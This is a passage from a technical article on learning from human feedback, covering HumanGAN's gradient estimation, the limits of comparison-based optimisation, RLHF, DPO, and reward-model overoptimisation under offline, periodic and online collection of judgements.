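where ε sets the size of the step. The slope pulls the sound towards higher acceptance, and the noise keeps scattering it. With small steps and enough of them, each sound appears in proportion to its acceptance, so one that scores 0.8 is twice as common as one that scores 0.4.

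A walk of many thousands of steps would require too many answers from listeners, so Ueda and colleagues collected all the answers beforehand. Listeners rated 6,000 pairs of sounds near real recordings, and a neural network learned to predict acceptance and its slope from the ratings. The resulting sounds had variances of 9.2 and 8.9 in the two dimensions, compared with 1.0 for real speech, so they spread about three times as far. New listeners rated their naturalness 69 out of 100 on average, close to the 73 they gave real voices.

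The team also trained a HumanGAN generator for comparison, and it collapsed unless they stopped training early. The generator used the network's predicted slopes instead of live answers, so the comparison isolates the effect of the objective. But the random walk's success depended partly on real speech. Where sounds were too poor for listeners to tell apart, the researchers added an artificial slope pointing back towards the recordings. In preliminary tests without it, the walk didn't converge.

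### The cost in a thousand dimensions

HumanGAN describes each output with only two numbers. With many more, most of each perturbation would be wasted. Suppose that listeners answer with perfect accuracy and that acceptance changes linearly near x. With R perturbations in d dimensions, the average squared length of the random error in the estimated slope is (d + 1)/R times the squared length of the true slope. This ratio is 0.6 in HumanGAN, where d is 2 and R is 5. In 1,000 dimensions, five perturbations give a ratio of about 200, so the estimate is almost all noise.

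Bringing the ratio back to 0.6 takes about 1,670 perturbations for each sound. With 100 sounds and four updates, that is roughly 670,000 comparisons, ten times as many as Stiennon and colleagues collected for their summarisation project. At ten seconds each, the comparisons would take about 1,900 hours of listening.

The judgements would also be harder to make. If σ stays at 1 in every dimension, a typical perturbation is about 22 times as long in 1,000 dimensions as in two, and both versions may no longer sound like speech. If σ shrinks to keep the length the same, the part of the change that affects acceptance becomes about 22 times smaller, perhaps too small to hear.

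In general, no algorithm can avoid needing more comparisons as the number of dimensions grows. Jamieson, Nowak and Recht (2012), in *Query Complexity of Derivative-Free Optimization*, studied optimisation using unreliable comparisons between two options. In a common model of human comparisons, answers become less reliable as the options get closer in quality. They proved that the error after T comparisons in n dimensions then cannot, in the worst case, shrink faster than √(n/T), even for a smooth function with a single optimum. Keeping the error constant with 500 times as many dimensions therefore takes at least 500 times as many comparisons. If people were as reliable on close calls as on easy ones, the error could shrink much faster, but the number of comparisons would still have to grow with n.

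Asking people to rank several outputs reduces the number of questions, since a full ranking of five images implies ten pairwise comparisons. Tang, Rybin and Chang (2023), in *Zeroth-Order Optimization Meets Human Feedback*, developed an estimator that uses such rankings and proved that it converges, though the number of rounds still grows in proportion to the dimension. On mathematical test functions, fully ranking ten points worked better than picking the best of 100. They also applied the method to images from the generator Stable Diffusion and reported more accurate hands and eyes after a few rounds. But the researchers did the ranking themselves, and their rankings changed only the random input behind each image, not the model.

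A problem with many dimensions can still be manageable if only a few of them matter. *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning* (2017) gives the example of a model that predicts a number from a list of features. Including every feature twice doubles the number of parameters but doesn't make the problem harder, and evolution strategies work as before once the noise and the step size are halved. Listeners may also respond to only a few properties of a voice, but the developer then has to find those properties in advance. Fujii and colleagues chose their two dimensions by how much speakers varied along them, and those aren't necessarily the dimensions listeners notice.

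### Is human feedback a GAN with a person as the discriminator?

HumanGAN is the most literal case of this comparison, and its creators describe the generator as "fooling" the crowdworkers. The comparison rests on four premises:

1. The judge separates wanted outputs from unwanted ones.
2. The generator trains to pass the judge.
3. The judge retrains against the generator.
4. The process ends in imitation of human examples.

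HumanGAN's listeners separate wanted sounds from unwanted ones, as a discriminator does, but on a different basis. They compare two synthetic sounds and report which is more natural, so they do not judge whether a sound is real or synthetic.

The analogy is strongest in how the generator trains. In both methods, the generator learns to produce output that the judge will accept, and the slope of the judge's score is passed back through the generator to update its parameters. The only difference is that a GAN calculates the slope, while HumanGAN estimates it.

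However, the listeners receive no examples labelled "human" or "generated", and no step of the method changes how they judge. Unlike a retrained discriminator, a listener who finds a vowel natural has no reason to mark it down when the generator overproduces it. HumanGAN is therefore a maximisation problem rather than a contest between two learners. Its objective rewards mode collapse, which in a GAN is a departure from the ideal outcome.

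HumanGAN's training objective includes no human examples for the generator to imitate. The generator can therefore learn to produce sounds that no speaker makes, as long as listeners accept them. HumanGAN was designed for this purpose, so the premise that training imitates human examples does not hold for it.

The best defense of the analogy is that people do learn to spot a model's habits. A rater who has read fifty summaries beginning with "So" may start to mark them down, much as a discriminator would. Experience with image evaluation makes this plausible. In *HYPE* (2019), a benchmark in which crowdworkers judge whether images are real or generated, one version of the task tells evaluators after each image whether they were right. Its designers also expected workers to learn the share of fake images by swapping information on forums, so they told everyone the share at the start. They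 didn't measure whether evaluators improved with practice.

Such learning would make a person more like a discriminator only if they saw human examples alongside the model's outputs, found out which were which, and kept up with every update. Otherwise they may learn to dislike a habit that human writers share. HumanGAN's listeners also compare two variants of the same output, which hides habits the variants share. If both sounds have a metallic tone, a listener who has grown tired of it can't express that by choosing between them.

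### "Is this real?" and "Is this good?"

HYPE tests whether people can tell generated images from real ones. In its cheaper version, each evaluator sees 50 real and 50 generated images without a time limit, and the score is the percentage they misjudge. A score of 50% means people do no better than chance. StyleGAN, an image generator, scored 27.6% on high-resolution faces and 50.7% on faces only 64 pixels wide. For the small faces, evaluators judged 62.2% of the generated images and 60.7% of the photographs to be real.

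The generator of small faces had succeeded completely at imitating photographs. Its score doesn't show whether the pictures were good, since a blurry photograph and an equally blurry fake are hard to tell apart. Training the generator on people's judgments of whether a picture is real or fake would not push it to make the faces sharper than the photographs.

An evaluator asked whether a person wrote the summary of the flatmate post would favour B, because it is vague and resembles what most people write, but one asked which summary is more helpful to the reader would favour A.

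HumanGAN's question falls between these two. "Natural" refers to human speech, but listeners judge it by their own sense of what a voice can sound like, without a recording to match. Sounding natural is most of what anyone would want from a single vowel, but a summary can read naturally and still leave out the main point.

### Human labels inside an ordinary GAN

People can also contribute to a GAN without replacing its discriminator. In *Human Annotations Improve GAN Performances*, Duan, Ong and Zhao (2019) asked crowdworkers to rate 600 generated and 400 real images on eight attributes, including colour, lighting, realism and weirdness. Ten workers rated each image on a five-point scale, which gave 80,000 ratings. Real images averaged 4.13 for realism and generated ones 3.17, while the ratings for colour hardly differed.

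The researchers then trained a network to predict the ratings and fed its predictions to the discriminator along with the discriminator's own analysis of each image. The discriminator still learned to separate real images from generated ones, but it could also use properties that people had considered worth describing. The workers finished their part before GAN training began.

The results were mixed. On small images from ImageNet, the inception score rose from 9.91 to 11.11. This automated measure is high when an image classifier recognises a clear object in each picture and a variety of objects across pictures. Replacing the predicted ratings with random numbers lowered the score to 7.07, so the content of the ratings mattered. On CIFAR-10, an image collection that nobody had rated, adding the predicted ratings lowered the score from 7.86 to 6.77. Duan and colleagues suggest that the predictions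 were wrong for images of a different resolution.

The researchers didn't ask people to judge the new images, which weakens the evidence even for ImageNet. They found that many of the images contained only meaningless blotches of colour. They also reported a small improvement in FID, which compares the statistics of generated and real images, but in *HYPE* FID didn't correlate with human judgements of faces.

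Lampinen et al. (2017), in *Improving image generative models with human interactions*, wanted a GAN to produce images that users would respond to well. They considered it far too slow to ask users at every training step, so they proposed to show 1,000 images 1,000 times each, train a model to predict the reactions, and add its predictions to the generator's objective. They tested this only on simulated reactions. The discriminator stayed in place and kept learning, but they froze the user model. If it had kept changing with the discriminator, its predictions would have drifted, with no new human reactions to correct them.

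## Reinforcement learning from human feedback: a learned stand-in for the rater

In the same year as Lampinen et al.'s simulated test, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, fitted a reward model to real people's judgements and kept refitting it while the policy trained. People judged a small sample of the policy's behaviour, and the reward model scored all of it. The policies controlled simulated robots and played Atari games, and RLHF for language models grew out of this work.

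### Why people can't supply every reward

One of the Atari runs lasted 50 million time steps, or about 930 hours of play, which is two million of the 1.7-second clips that evaluators watched. Evaluators took 3 to 5 seconds to compare two clips, so pairing up all the clips and judging each pair once would take about 1,100 hours for a single run of one game. Christiano and colleagues instead used 5,500 comparisons per game, which covered about half of one percent of the play and took roughly five hours.

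Language models start out fluent, but their training still uses many more outputs than people can judge. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) trained policies on two million generated texts but used at most 60,000 human labels. The Reddit summariser in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* generated a million summaries during training, about 15 for every human comparison.

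### Three processes running side by side

The 2017 method has two neural networks, a policy and a reward model, and three processes that keep them up to date:

1. The policy acts in the game or simulation, and a policy gradient method adjusts it to earn more predicted reward.
2. A program picks pairs of clips from this play and shows them to a person, who chooses the better one, declares a tie or answers "can't tell".
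3. The reward model trains on the comparisons collected so far.

These processes run asynchronously, so the policy keeps training while an evaluator decides, and the reward model's new parameters take effect as they arrive. The reward therefore changes during training, which is one reason Christiano and colleagues chose policy gradient methods. Refitting the reward model was necessary because policies did worse when all the comparisons came from the start of training.

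The contractors who judged the clips weren't experts. They were given a one- or two-sentence description of the task and, for Atari, were asked to play the game for five minutes first. They were told to pick the clip in which "better things happen". When choosing which pairs to show them, the program gave priority to those on which several reward models disagreed, though this didn't help on every task.

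### From choices to rewards

The evaluator gives one verdict on a whole clip, but the reward model has to score each step within it. Let R₁ and R₂ be the sums of the predicted rewards over the two clips. The Bradley–Terry formula then gives the probability that the evaluator prefers clip 1:

P = 1/(1 + exp(R₂ − R₁))

Training minimises the cross-entropy loss, added up over all the comparisons:

loss = −(μ₁ × log P + μ₂ × log(1 − P))

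If the evaluator chose clip 1, μ₁ is 1 and μ₂ is 0. For a tie, both are 0.5, and the loss is lowest when the two totals are equal. "Can't tell" answers don't enter the data. Over hundreds of comparisons, steps where a robot stumbles will appear more often in losing clips than in winning ones, so their predicted rewards will fall.

People sometimes press the wrong key, even when one clip is obviously better. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed that 10% of answers are random, which replaces P with 0.9P + 0.05. Suppose the totals differ by 5 and an evaluator picks the worse clip by mistake. Under the plain formula, the loss is 5.0 and would be higher if the gap were wider. With the adjustment, the loss is 2.9 and can never exceed 3.0. The resulting update to the gap is about nine times smaller, so one mistake does little to change a difference that many other comparisons support.

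Christiano and colleagues collected comparisons because people gave them more consistently than scores. Ziegler and colleagues had the same experience with text. Christiano's team also tested what would happen if people could score perfectly, by fitting the reward model to each clip's exact total reward. On the robot tasks, comparisons still worked much better, probably because the rewards varied so much in size that the totals were hard to predict. In the Atari games, where the team had reduced each reward to little more than its sign, neither method was consistently better.

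Clip length also mattered. With single frames, the robot tasks would have needed many more comparisons to reach the same results. Longer clips provided more information per comparison but less per frame. Evaluators needed a moment to understand any clip, so the team used the shortest clips for which judging time grew in proportion to length.

### Robots, Atari games and a backflip

To measure how well the method worked, Christiano and colleagues used tasks with a known reward and hid the reward from the policy. They blacked out the score on the Atari screen and kept episodes from ending early, such as when a robot falls over, because these cues can reveal the goal.

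On eight simulated robot tasks, training on 700 human comparisons worked nearly as well as training on the true reward. The team also replaced the evaluators with a program that always chose the clip with the higher true reward. On most tasks, human answers ranged from half as efficient as the program's to equally efficient. Human answers were clearly better on one task, which involved a walking robot called Ant. The evaluators had been told to prefer an upright robot, and this apparently helped it learn to walk. Policies trained on 1,400 of the program's answers did slightly better than those trained on the true reward, possibly because the reward model also gives credit for behaviour that usually comes before a reward, which makes the task easier to learn.

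Results were mixed on seven Atari games, each with 5,500 human comparisons. In the racing game Enduro, a policy that acts at random rarely passes another car, so it seldom earns points to learn from. People rewarded any progress towards passing, and the policy trained on their comparisons beat one trained on the game's score with a comparable algorithm. In Qbert, the policy trained on human comparisons never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. In Breakout and Space Invaders, even training on the program's error-free answers didn't match training on the score. Each human result comes from a single run, and one of the researchers judged the clips for two of the robot tasks, so small differences mean little.

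The final experiments had no predefined reward to hide from the learner. The researchers taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips and land upright, using 900 comparisons that took less than an hour. They judged the clips themselves, and the evidence of success is a video. A discriminator would have needed examples of one-legged robots doing backflips, and it's unclear how to write a formula that rewards the movement. The evaluator only had to recognise which of two attempts looked more like a backflip.

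Even the larger experiments were inexpensive. Training on one Atari game cost about $25 in computing, and the five hours of human judging would have cost about $36 at the US minimum wage.

### The language-model version

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, described InstructGPT, the OpenAI model that preceded ChatGPT. They started from GPT-3, a language model trained to predict internet text, and followed a sequence that became standard:

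1. Supervised start: about 40 contractors wrote demonstrations, and GPT-3 trained to imitate them. This dataset had about 13,000 prompts.
2. Comparisons: for 33,000 prompts, evaluators ranked between four and nine answers. Ranking nine answers gives 36 pairwise comparisons.
3. Reward model: the team took a supervised model, replaced its last layer with one that outputs a single number, and fitted it to the comparisons.
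4. Policy optimisation: the supervised model wrote new answers to 31,000 prompts, the reward model scored them, and reinforcement learning updated the policy with a KL penalty.

The last step used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a policy gradient method that limits how much the policy changes in each update. Another network, the value function, predicts the reward and serves as the baseline.

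The pairs from one ranking share the same few answers, so the reward model overfitted in a single pass when Ouyang and colleagues shuffled all the pairs into one dataset. They instead processed all the pairs for each prompt together. They used a reward model with 6 billion parameters even for their largest policy, which had 175 billion, because training a 175-billion-parameter reward model could be unstable.

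Evaluators preferred the largest InstructGPT model to GPT-3 in 85% of comparisons, but that figure includes the effect of the demonstrations. InstructGPT won 73% of the time against a model trained on the demonstrations alone, so the comparisons and reinforcement learning added a good deal. Similarly, evaluators preferred the summariser's summaries to human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times larger trained only to imitate human summaries. Neither result shows that an hour spent on comparisons improves a model more than an hour spent on demonstrations. Stiennon and colleagues say they couldn't afford to collect an equivalent amount of high-quality demonstrations as a control.

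RLHF also made InstructGPT worse at some tasks, including reading comprehension and translation from French. Ouyang and colleagues greatly reduced these declines by mixing the RLHF updates with updates on the kind of text GPT-3 was originally trained on.

Two studies tested how closely reward models match the people they replace. Ouyang and colleagues divided their evaluators into five groups and fitted reward models to four groups at a time. The models predicted 72.4% of the choices made by people in those groups and 69.6% of the choices made by the group left out, so most of what they learned wasn't specific to the individuals. Stiennon and colleagues asked people to improve summaries with small edits. Their larger reward model preferred the edited version 82.8% of the time, almost as often as a separate set of evaluators (84.1%). But when the edit made the summary shorter, the reward model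 preferred it only 62.6% of the time, compared with 76.4% for people, which revealed a bias towards length that the model's average accuracy had hidden.

### The best policy under a KL penalty

The KL penalty determines what RLHF would converge to if training worked perfectly. Let π₀(y) be the probability that the starting policy gives to an output y, π(y) the probability under the current policy, and r(y) the reward. For a single prompt, training maximises the average of

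r(y) − β × log(π(y)/π₀(y))

over outputs drawn from π. The best possible policy is

π*(y) = π₀(y) × exp(r(y)/β)/Z

where Z is the sum of π₀(y) × exp(r(y)/β) over all outputs. To prove this, take the logarithm of both sides and solve for the reward:

r(y) = β × log(π*(y)/π₀(y)) + β × log Z

Now substitute the right-hand side for r(y) in the objective. The π₀ terms cancel, which leaves

β × log Z − β × (average of log(π(y)/π*(y)))

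The first term doesn't depend on π. The average in the second term is the KL divergence of π from π*, which is never negative and is zero only if the two are identical. The objective is therefore highest when π equals π*.

Ziegler and colleagues compared this optimum with what PPO achieved when the reward was a classifier's score of how positive a text was. They estimated the optimum by drawing many texts from the starting policy and weighting each by exp(r/β). PPO was still well short of the optimum after two million training texts, but longer training closed most of the gap. An actual run may therefore stop well before it reaches the optimum that the formula describes.

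### Dropping the separate reward model

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, used the same formula in reverse. If a policy is optimal for some reward, that reward must be β × log(π/π₀) plus the constant β × log Z. The constant is the same for any two answers to one prompt, and the Bradley–Terry formula depends only on the difference between their rewards, so the constant cancels:

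P(A preferred to B) = 1/(1 + exp(β × log(π(B)/π₀(B)) − β × log(π(A)/π₀(A))))

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) fits this formula to the evaluators' choices by adjusting the policy itself. Suppose the policy is now twice as likely as the starting policy to write A, and half as likely to write B. With β at 0.5, the formula predicts a 67% probability that an evaluator would prefer A. If the evaluator chose A, the update makes A more likely relative to B. The update is larger when the formula had predicted the wrong choice. A and B are fixed texts whose probabilities have ordinary gradients, so DPO needs neither a policy gradient nor new outputs during training.

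Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO on the comparisons that Stiennon and colleagues had collected. With GPT-4 as the judge, DPO's summaries beat human-written ones about 61% of the time, and PPO's did so 57% of the time. In direct comparisons, people preferred DPO's summaries to PPO's 58% of the time. The largest models in these tests had only 6 billion parameters. DPO learns only from the outputs in its dataset, whereas a reward model can score new outputs that the policy produces later. According to the newsletter Interconnects in 2024, DPO was easier to scale, but PPO-style methods could reach better results.

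### RLHF in current post-training

Developers use RLHF during post-training, the stages that follow a language model's initial training on large amounts of text, and they usually repeat the steps. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), production teams keep updating the preference data, the reward models and the prompts. Interconnects reported that Meta used six rounds of preference data for Llama 3.1 in 2024, combining rejection sampling, supervised training and DPO. In rejection sampling, the model writes several answers to a prompt and trains on the one with the highest score. A reward model can therefore still help choose training data when DPO updates the policy.

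*Meta-Learned Reward Shaping for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) lists PPO, DPO and GRPO as the standard choices for the policy update. GRPO (group relative policy optimisation) is a policy gradient method that doesn't need a value function. It generates several answers to the same prompt and uses their average score as the baseline.

Lambert writes that the balance between human and AI preference data in the latest models is unknown. As of 2026, no developer of an open model had released its full human preference data together with the methods used to collect it. Many teams new to RLHF avoid the expense of collecting human preferences by using AI feedback or a ready-made reward model. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open post-training recipe, uses a ready-made reward model. Its RLHF stage takes prompts from HH-RLHF, a dataset of human preferences, but ignores the preferences during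 training. An existing 8-billion-parameter reward model supplies the scores, with a penalty for length, so any human judgement reaches the policy only through that model.

### Where each arrangement ends up

Suppose people write three kinds of summary of the post about the flatmate. Of these, 60% are vague, 30% mention the unpaid rent, and 10% mention both the rent and the shared lease. A policy has learned to imitate people's summaries and writes the three kinds in the same proportions. Evaluators' preferences correspond to rewards of 0, 1 and 2 respectively.

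With β at 1, the optimal policy gives the three kinds weights of 0.6 × exp(0) = 0.60, 0.3 × exp(1) = 0.82 and 0.1 × exp(2) = 0.74. Dividing each by their total, 2.15, gives 28%, 38% and 34%. The other arrangements lead to different mixtures:

| | Vague | Rent only | Rent and lease | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal adversarial imitation | 60% | 30% | 10% | 0.50 |
| RLHF, β = 1 | 28% | 38% | 34% | 1.06 |
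| RLHF, β = 0.25 | 0.2% | 5% | 95% | 1.94 |
| Pure maximisation of approval | 0% | 0% | 100% | 2.00 |

Ideal adversarial imitation changes nothing, because the policy already matches the human examples. HumanGAN's objective corresponds to the last row, with listeners' approval as the reward. RLHF can end up close to either result, depending on β. With β at 1, more than a quarter of the summaries are still vague after perfect training, because making them rarer would increase the KL penalty more than the reward. With β at 0.25, removing the penalty would raise the average reward by at most 0.06 but eliminate the remaining variety.

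These figures assume that the rewards are correct. A low β also amplifies the reward model's mistakes, which can lead to overoptimisation.

Unlike a discriminator, RLHF can also favor outputs that no person has written. A fourth kind of summary might be better than any human example and have a reward of 3. If the starting policy wrote it 0.1% of the time, RLHF with β at 0.25 would raise its share to 34%, whereas an ideal discriminator would reject it. The starting policy must have some chance of writing it, because the formula multiplies the starting probability and zero would remain zero. In practice, evaluators in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* preferred summaries from the larger model trained with RLHF to human-written ones about 65% of the time, after an adjustment for length.

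The table below compares the three arrangements in their basic forms.

| | Discriminator | Direct human judge | Reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human input | Examples of good outputs | Judgements throughout training, on the generator's own outputs | Comparisons of a small sample of outputs, often after some demonstrations |
| Updating | Retrains in every cycle on the generator's new outputs | No deliberate retraining, though people's standards may drift | Stays fixed during a round or refits as new comparisons arrive |
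| Ideal end point | The same mixture as the human examples | Only the most approved output | The starting mixture, weighted by exp(r/β) |
| Typical failure | Mode collapse, or gradients that vanish or become unstable | Too few judgements for complex outputs, and mode collapse | High scores for outputs that people would not prefer |

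## Collecting new judgements as the model changes

A reward model learns from outputs the policy wrote before training, but it then scores outputs the policy writes during training. Suppose the starting policy summarised the flatmate post in 10 to 30 words, and evaluators usually preferred the longer summaries because those mentioned the unpaid rent and the lease. A reward model fitted to these choices may reward length itself. This does little harm between 10 and 30 words, but reinforcement learning can push the policy to write 60 words and then 100, and no evaluator has compared summaries that long.

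The shift can be very large. Dong, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF Workflow*, point to a training run at Anthropic in which the trained policy was, on average, more than e²⁵ (about 70 billion) times as likely as the starting policy to write its answers. In a 200-word answer, making each word 13% more likely is enough to produce that ratio. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, found that a fixed reward model becomes worse at distinguishing between the policy's new outputs, so its scores provide little signal for the policy gradient.

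The usual remedy is to ask people about the policy's current outputs and refit the reward model.

### Measuring overoptimisation

Overoptimisation is training past the point where a higher reward-model score still means better outputs. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the first careful measurement of it in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Because human judgements would have cost too much, they used the 6-billion-parameter reward model from InstructGPT as a simulated evaluator and treated its scores as the truth. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of outputs and fitted smaller reward models to 90% of those labels. They then trained a policy against each smaller model and tracked how the simulated evaluator scored the policy's outputs.

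The simulated evaluator's score rose at first, reached a peak and then fell, even as the small model's score kept rising. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence between the trained policy and the starting policy. With reinforcement learning, the true score followed

R(d) = d × (α − β × log d)

where α reflects the early gains and β how strongly they reverse. Setting the slope to zero puts the peak at d = exp(α/β − 1), where the score is β × d. For example, if α is 0.3 and β is 0.1, the score peaks at 0.74 when d is 7.4, and it is back to zero when d is 20.

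For best-of-n sampling, in which the policy writes n answers and the reward model picks one, the formula was R(d) = d × (α − β × d). Gao and colleagues chose it using results for n up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results for n up to 60,000. Larger reward models and more comparisons both improved the true score. Adding a KL penalty didn't change the true score at any given distance from the starting policy, so it had the same effect as stopping early. The researchers caution that this result may depend on their training settings.

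Methods without a separate reward model have the same problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement learning formula also fits DPO and similar methods, with quality measured by win rates that GPT-4 judged.

Gao and colleagues distinguish two main causes. The first is noise in the reward model's scores. Choosing the highest-scoring outputs partly means choosing those whose errors happen to raise their scores, so if the errors vary as much as true quality does, only half of any gain in score is real. This noise slows progress but doesn't reverse it. The second cause, as in the length example, is that a pattern that held for the judged outputs stops holding for new ones, and further training makes the outputs worse.

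New rounds of judgements should help with the second cause. If α and β stay the same in every round and the distances add up, dividing a total distance d into k rounds raises the final score by

β × d × log k

In the example above, using four rounds instead of one to cover a distance of 7.4 would raise the score from 0.74 to 1.76. The formula can't hold for every number of rounds, since the gain would then grow without limit. Gao and colleagues left its assumptions for others to test. Their simulated evaluator is correct by definition, so the experiment leaves out the mistakes that human raters make.

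### Offline, periodic and online collection

In offline collection, people make all the comparisons before the policy starts training. In periodic collection, developers alternate between gathering a batch of comparisons and training on it, and the newest policy generates the outputs for the next batch. In online collection, people make comparisons during training, while the reward model and the policy keep updating. Many papers call periodic collection "online" or "iterative".

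Offline collection is the simplest to organise, but *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) notes that its dataset limits what the reward model can learn. Periodic collection removes that limit but requires more computing. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (2026) describes a version in which every round trains a new reward model and policy from their original starting points, using all the comparisons so far. With k equal rounds, training therefore processes (k + 1)/2 times as many comparisons as a single offline run, or 5.5 times as many for ten rounds. Shorter periods give better results but require more retraining. Online collection avoids this retraining by adjusting the existing models slightly as each batch arrives, and it may also need fewer judgements.

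Christiano and colleagues used online collection for their robots and Atari games, but they also tested gathering the same number of comparisons all at the beginning of training. In Pong, this sometimes produced a policy that learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to extremely long volleys that repeated the same sequence of events.

In this test, a program that knew the true reward made the comparisons, so wrong answers can't explain the failure. The problem was the choice of clips. An untrained Pong player loses most points and rarely scores, so the reward model probably learned a lot about losing and little about scoring from early clips. Christiano and colleagues concluded that the reward model had captured only part of the true reward, and that people need to give feedback throughout training.

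The rate of feedback can change during training. In the main experiments, the number of comparisons per training step fell in inverse proportion to the number of steps so far, so steps 1 million to 2 million got about as many comparisons as steps 10 million to 20 million. This schedule gave the policy a reasonable reward model early on and left some comparisons for the new situations it reached later. Human contractors followed the schedule only approximately, and the researchers attribute one robot's irregular progress to a contractor who deviated from it.

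### Weekly rounds at Anthropic

Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, applied periodic collection to a language model with 52 billion parameters. Crowdworkers chatted with the model and chose the more helpful of two responses at each turn. The team repeated four steps:

1. Train the best policy possible with the current reward model.
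2. Let crowdworkers chat with this policy and compare its responses.
3. Add the new comparisons to the existing ones.
4. Train a new reward model on the combined data, and use it to train a new policy.

They updated the models about once a week for roughly five weeks, which produced 22,000 comparisons. They already had 44,000 comparisons of responses from the initial model, and 52,000 from a stage of rejection sampling, in which a reward model usually picked the best of 16 responses before a crowdworker saw it.

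Crowdworkers clearly preferred the policies from the weekly rounds to those trained only on the earlier data, but the newer policies were also trained on about 20% more data and with better settings. To rule out these explanations, Bai and colleagues trained two policies with identical settings and equal amounts of data, one on the 44,000 comparisons from the initial model and the other on a mixture of about 15,000 from each of the three sources. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the policy trained on the mixture, so the quantity of data does not explain its advantage.

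The test doesn't show how much the weekly retraining contributed, because the mixture contained as much rejection-sampling data as weekly data. The group of crowdworkers also changed during the project, and the researchers think its quality probably improved. The newer comparisons may therefore have involved better judgement as well as better responses.

The final reward model predicted crowdworkers' choices with 74% accuracy for the initial model's responses, 70% for the rejection-sampling responses and 67% for the weekly policies' responses. Bai and colleagues think accuracy fell because good responses are harder to tell apart. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, even a perfect reward model would lose accuracy as the two responses became closer in quality, because people's choices would become more random. Lower accuracy therefore doesn't prove that the reward model has got worse. The weekly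 responses also made up less than a fifth of the data, so the reward model had fewer of them to learn from.

Weekly rounds didn't eliminate overoptimisation. When crowdworkers compared versions of the policy from different points in training, the improvement didn't match what the reward model predicted. The researchers attribute a significant part of the mismatch to the shift in the policy's outputs.

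### What to keep from earlier rounds

After each round, developers must decide what to do with the old dataset, reward model and policy. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) compared the options over four rounds. A 7-billion-parameter reward model simulated the evaluator, and each round added comparisons for 1,000 prompts. The other models were small, with 410 million parameters in the policy and 70 million in most of the reward models.

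| Decision | Options | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Which comparisons to use | The latest round, all rounds pooled, or a fixed-size sample from all rounds | Pooling worked best |
| Which reward model to use | The latest, the average score of all, the lowest score of all, or one model with averaged parameters | Combining models gave little benefit over the latest, except with larger reward models |
| Where to restart the policy | The original starting policy, the last round's policy, or a point between them | The original starting policy was the most reliable |

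Pooling gave the reward model more data as well as older data. By the fourth round, it had four times as many comparisons as in the latest round alone. A reward model trained on the fixed-size sample, which also included old comparisons, did only slightly better than one trained on the latest round, so most of the benefit of pooling probably came from having more data. Combining reward models was more useful when they had 160 million parameters, and by the fourth round, using their average or lowest score worked nearly as well as pooling.

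Continuing from the last round's policy was risky, because a policy that had overoptimised once seldom recovered. Its average true score stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth rounds, partly because long training had reduced the variety of its outputs. Starting from a point between the old and new policies worked better on average but couldn't rescue the worst runs. Restarting from the original policy avoided these problems, but the policy then has to relearn in each round what it achieved in the last, which limits how far it can improve.

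When each round restarted from the original policy, further rounds prevented true scores from collapsing, whichever comparisons the reward model learned from. First-round policies had negative true scores beyond a KL divergence of about 200, whereas fourth-round policies still had positive scores at that distance. But the gains became small after about three rounds, and some overoptimisation remained in every design. The formula from Gao and colleagues also suggests that gains should shrink, since log k rises by 0.69 from one round to two but by only 0.29 from three to four.

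In each of three rounds of the recipe from Dong and colleagues, an 8-billion-parameter model wrote 16 answers to each of 20,000 prompts. A reward model picked the best and worst answers to each prompt, and DPO trained the policy on the pairs from all rounds so far. Continuing from the previous round's policy halved the training time with no visible loss of quality.

The choice of reference model may explain the difference. Dong and colleagues always used the original policy as the reference, so every round penalized the policy for moving away from it. When Wolf and colleagues continued from a later policy, they measured the KL penalty from that policy, and the penalty was very weak. *TPMM-DPO* (2026) describes the same danger in DPO, where any errors a policy has picked up carry over and may grow if that policy becomes the next round's reference. Neither experiment tested this explanation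 directly.

The final model won 31.3% of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark that uses an AI judge and corrects for length. A model trained with offline DPO won 22.5%. The reward model, trained on public preference datasets, scored all the outputs during the three rounds, without any human judgements. The result suggests that judging a policy's current outputs helps even when the reward model is not updated. But without updates, the reward model also keeps its biases. The policy's answers became significantly longer, and Dong and colleagues tested a length penalty to counteract this.

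### Designing the feedback loop

Short rounds keep the reward model close to the policy but require more frequent retraining and leave fewer new judgements in each round. Very small batches may be useless at the start. In experiments by Gao and colleagues, reward models of every size did barely better than chance with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. Training on the same comparisons four times didn't help, while collecting four times as many helped a lot. Later rounds can be smaller if developers pool the data. It also makes sense to time rounds by how much the policy has changed rather than by a fixed schedule, since a policy that has hardly changed will mostly produce outputs similar to those people have already judged.

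New comparisons cover the policy's current outputs, but old ones remain useful if each round restarts from the original policy. The policy then begins by writing the kind of output that people judged in the first round, and the reward model has to score those outputs correctly too. Keeping all the comparisons means each reward model takes more compute to train than the last. It can also preserve outdated judgements, for example if evaluators have since received new instructions.

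The outputs that people compare also need to vary. RLHF tends to narrow a policy's range, and evaluators have little basis for choosing between two nearly identical summaries. Bai and colleagues let crowdworkers talk to several versions of the policy at once, taken from different rounds and different points in training. Dong and colleagues generated half the answers at a higher temperature, which makes word choice more random, and dropped pairs of identical answers. Pairing the best answer with the worst gives a clear contrast but provides fewer examples of close calls.

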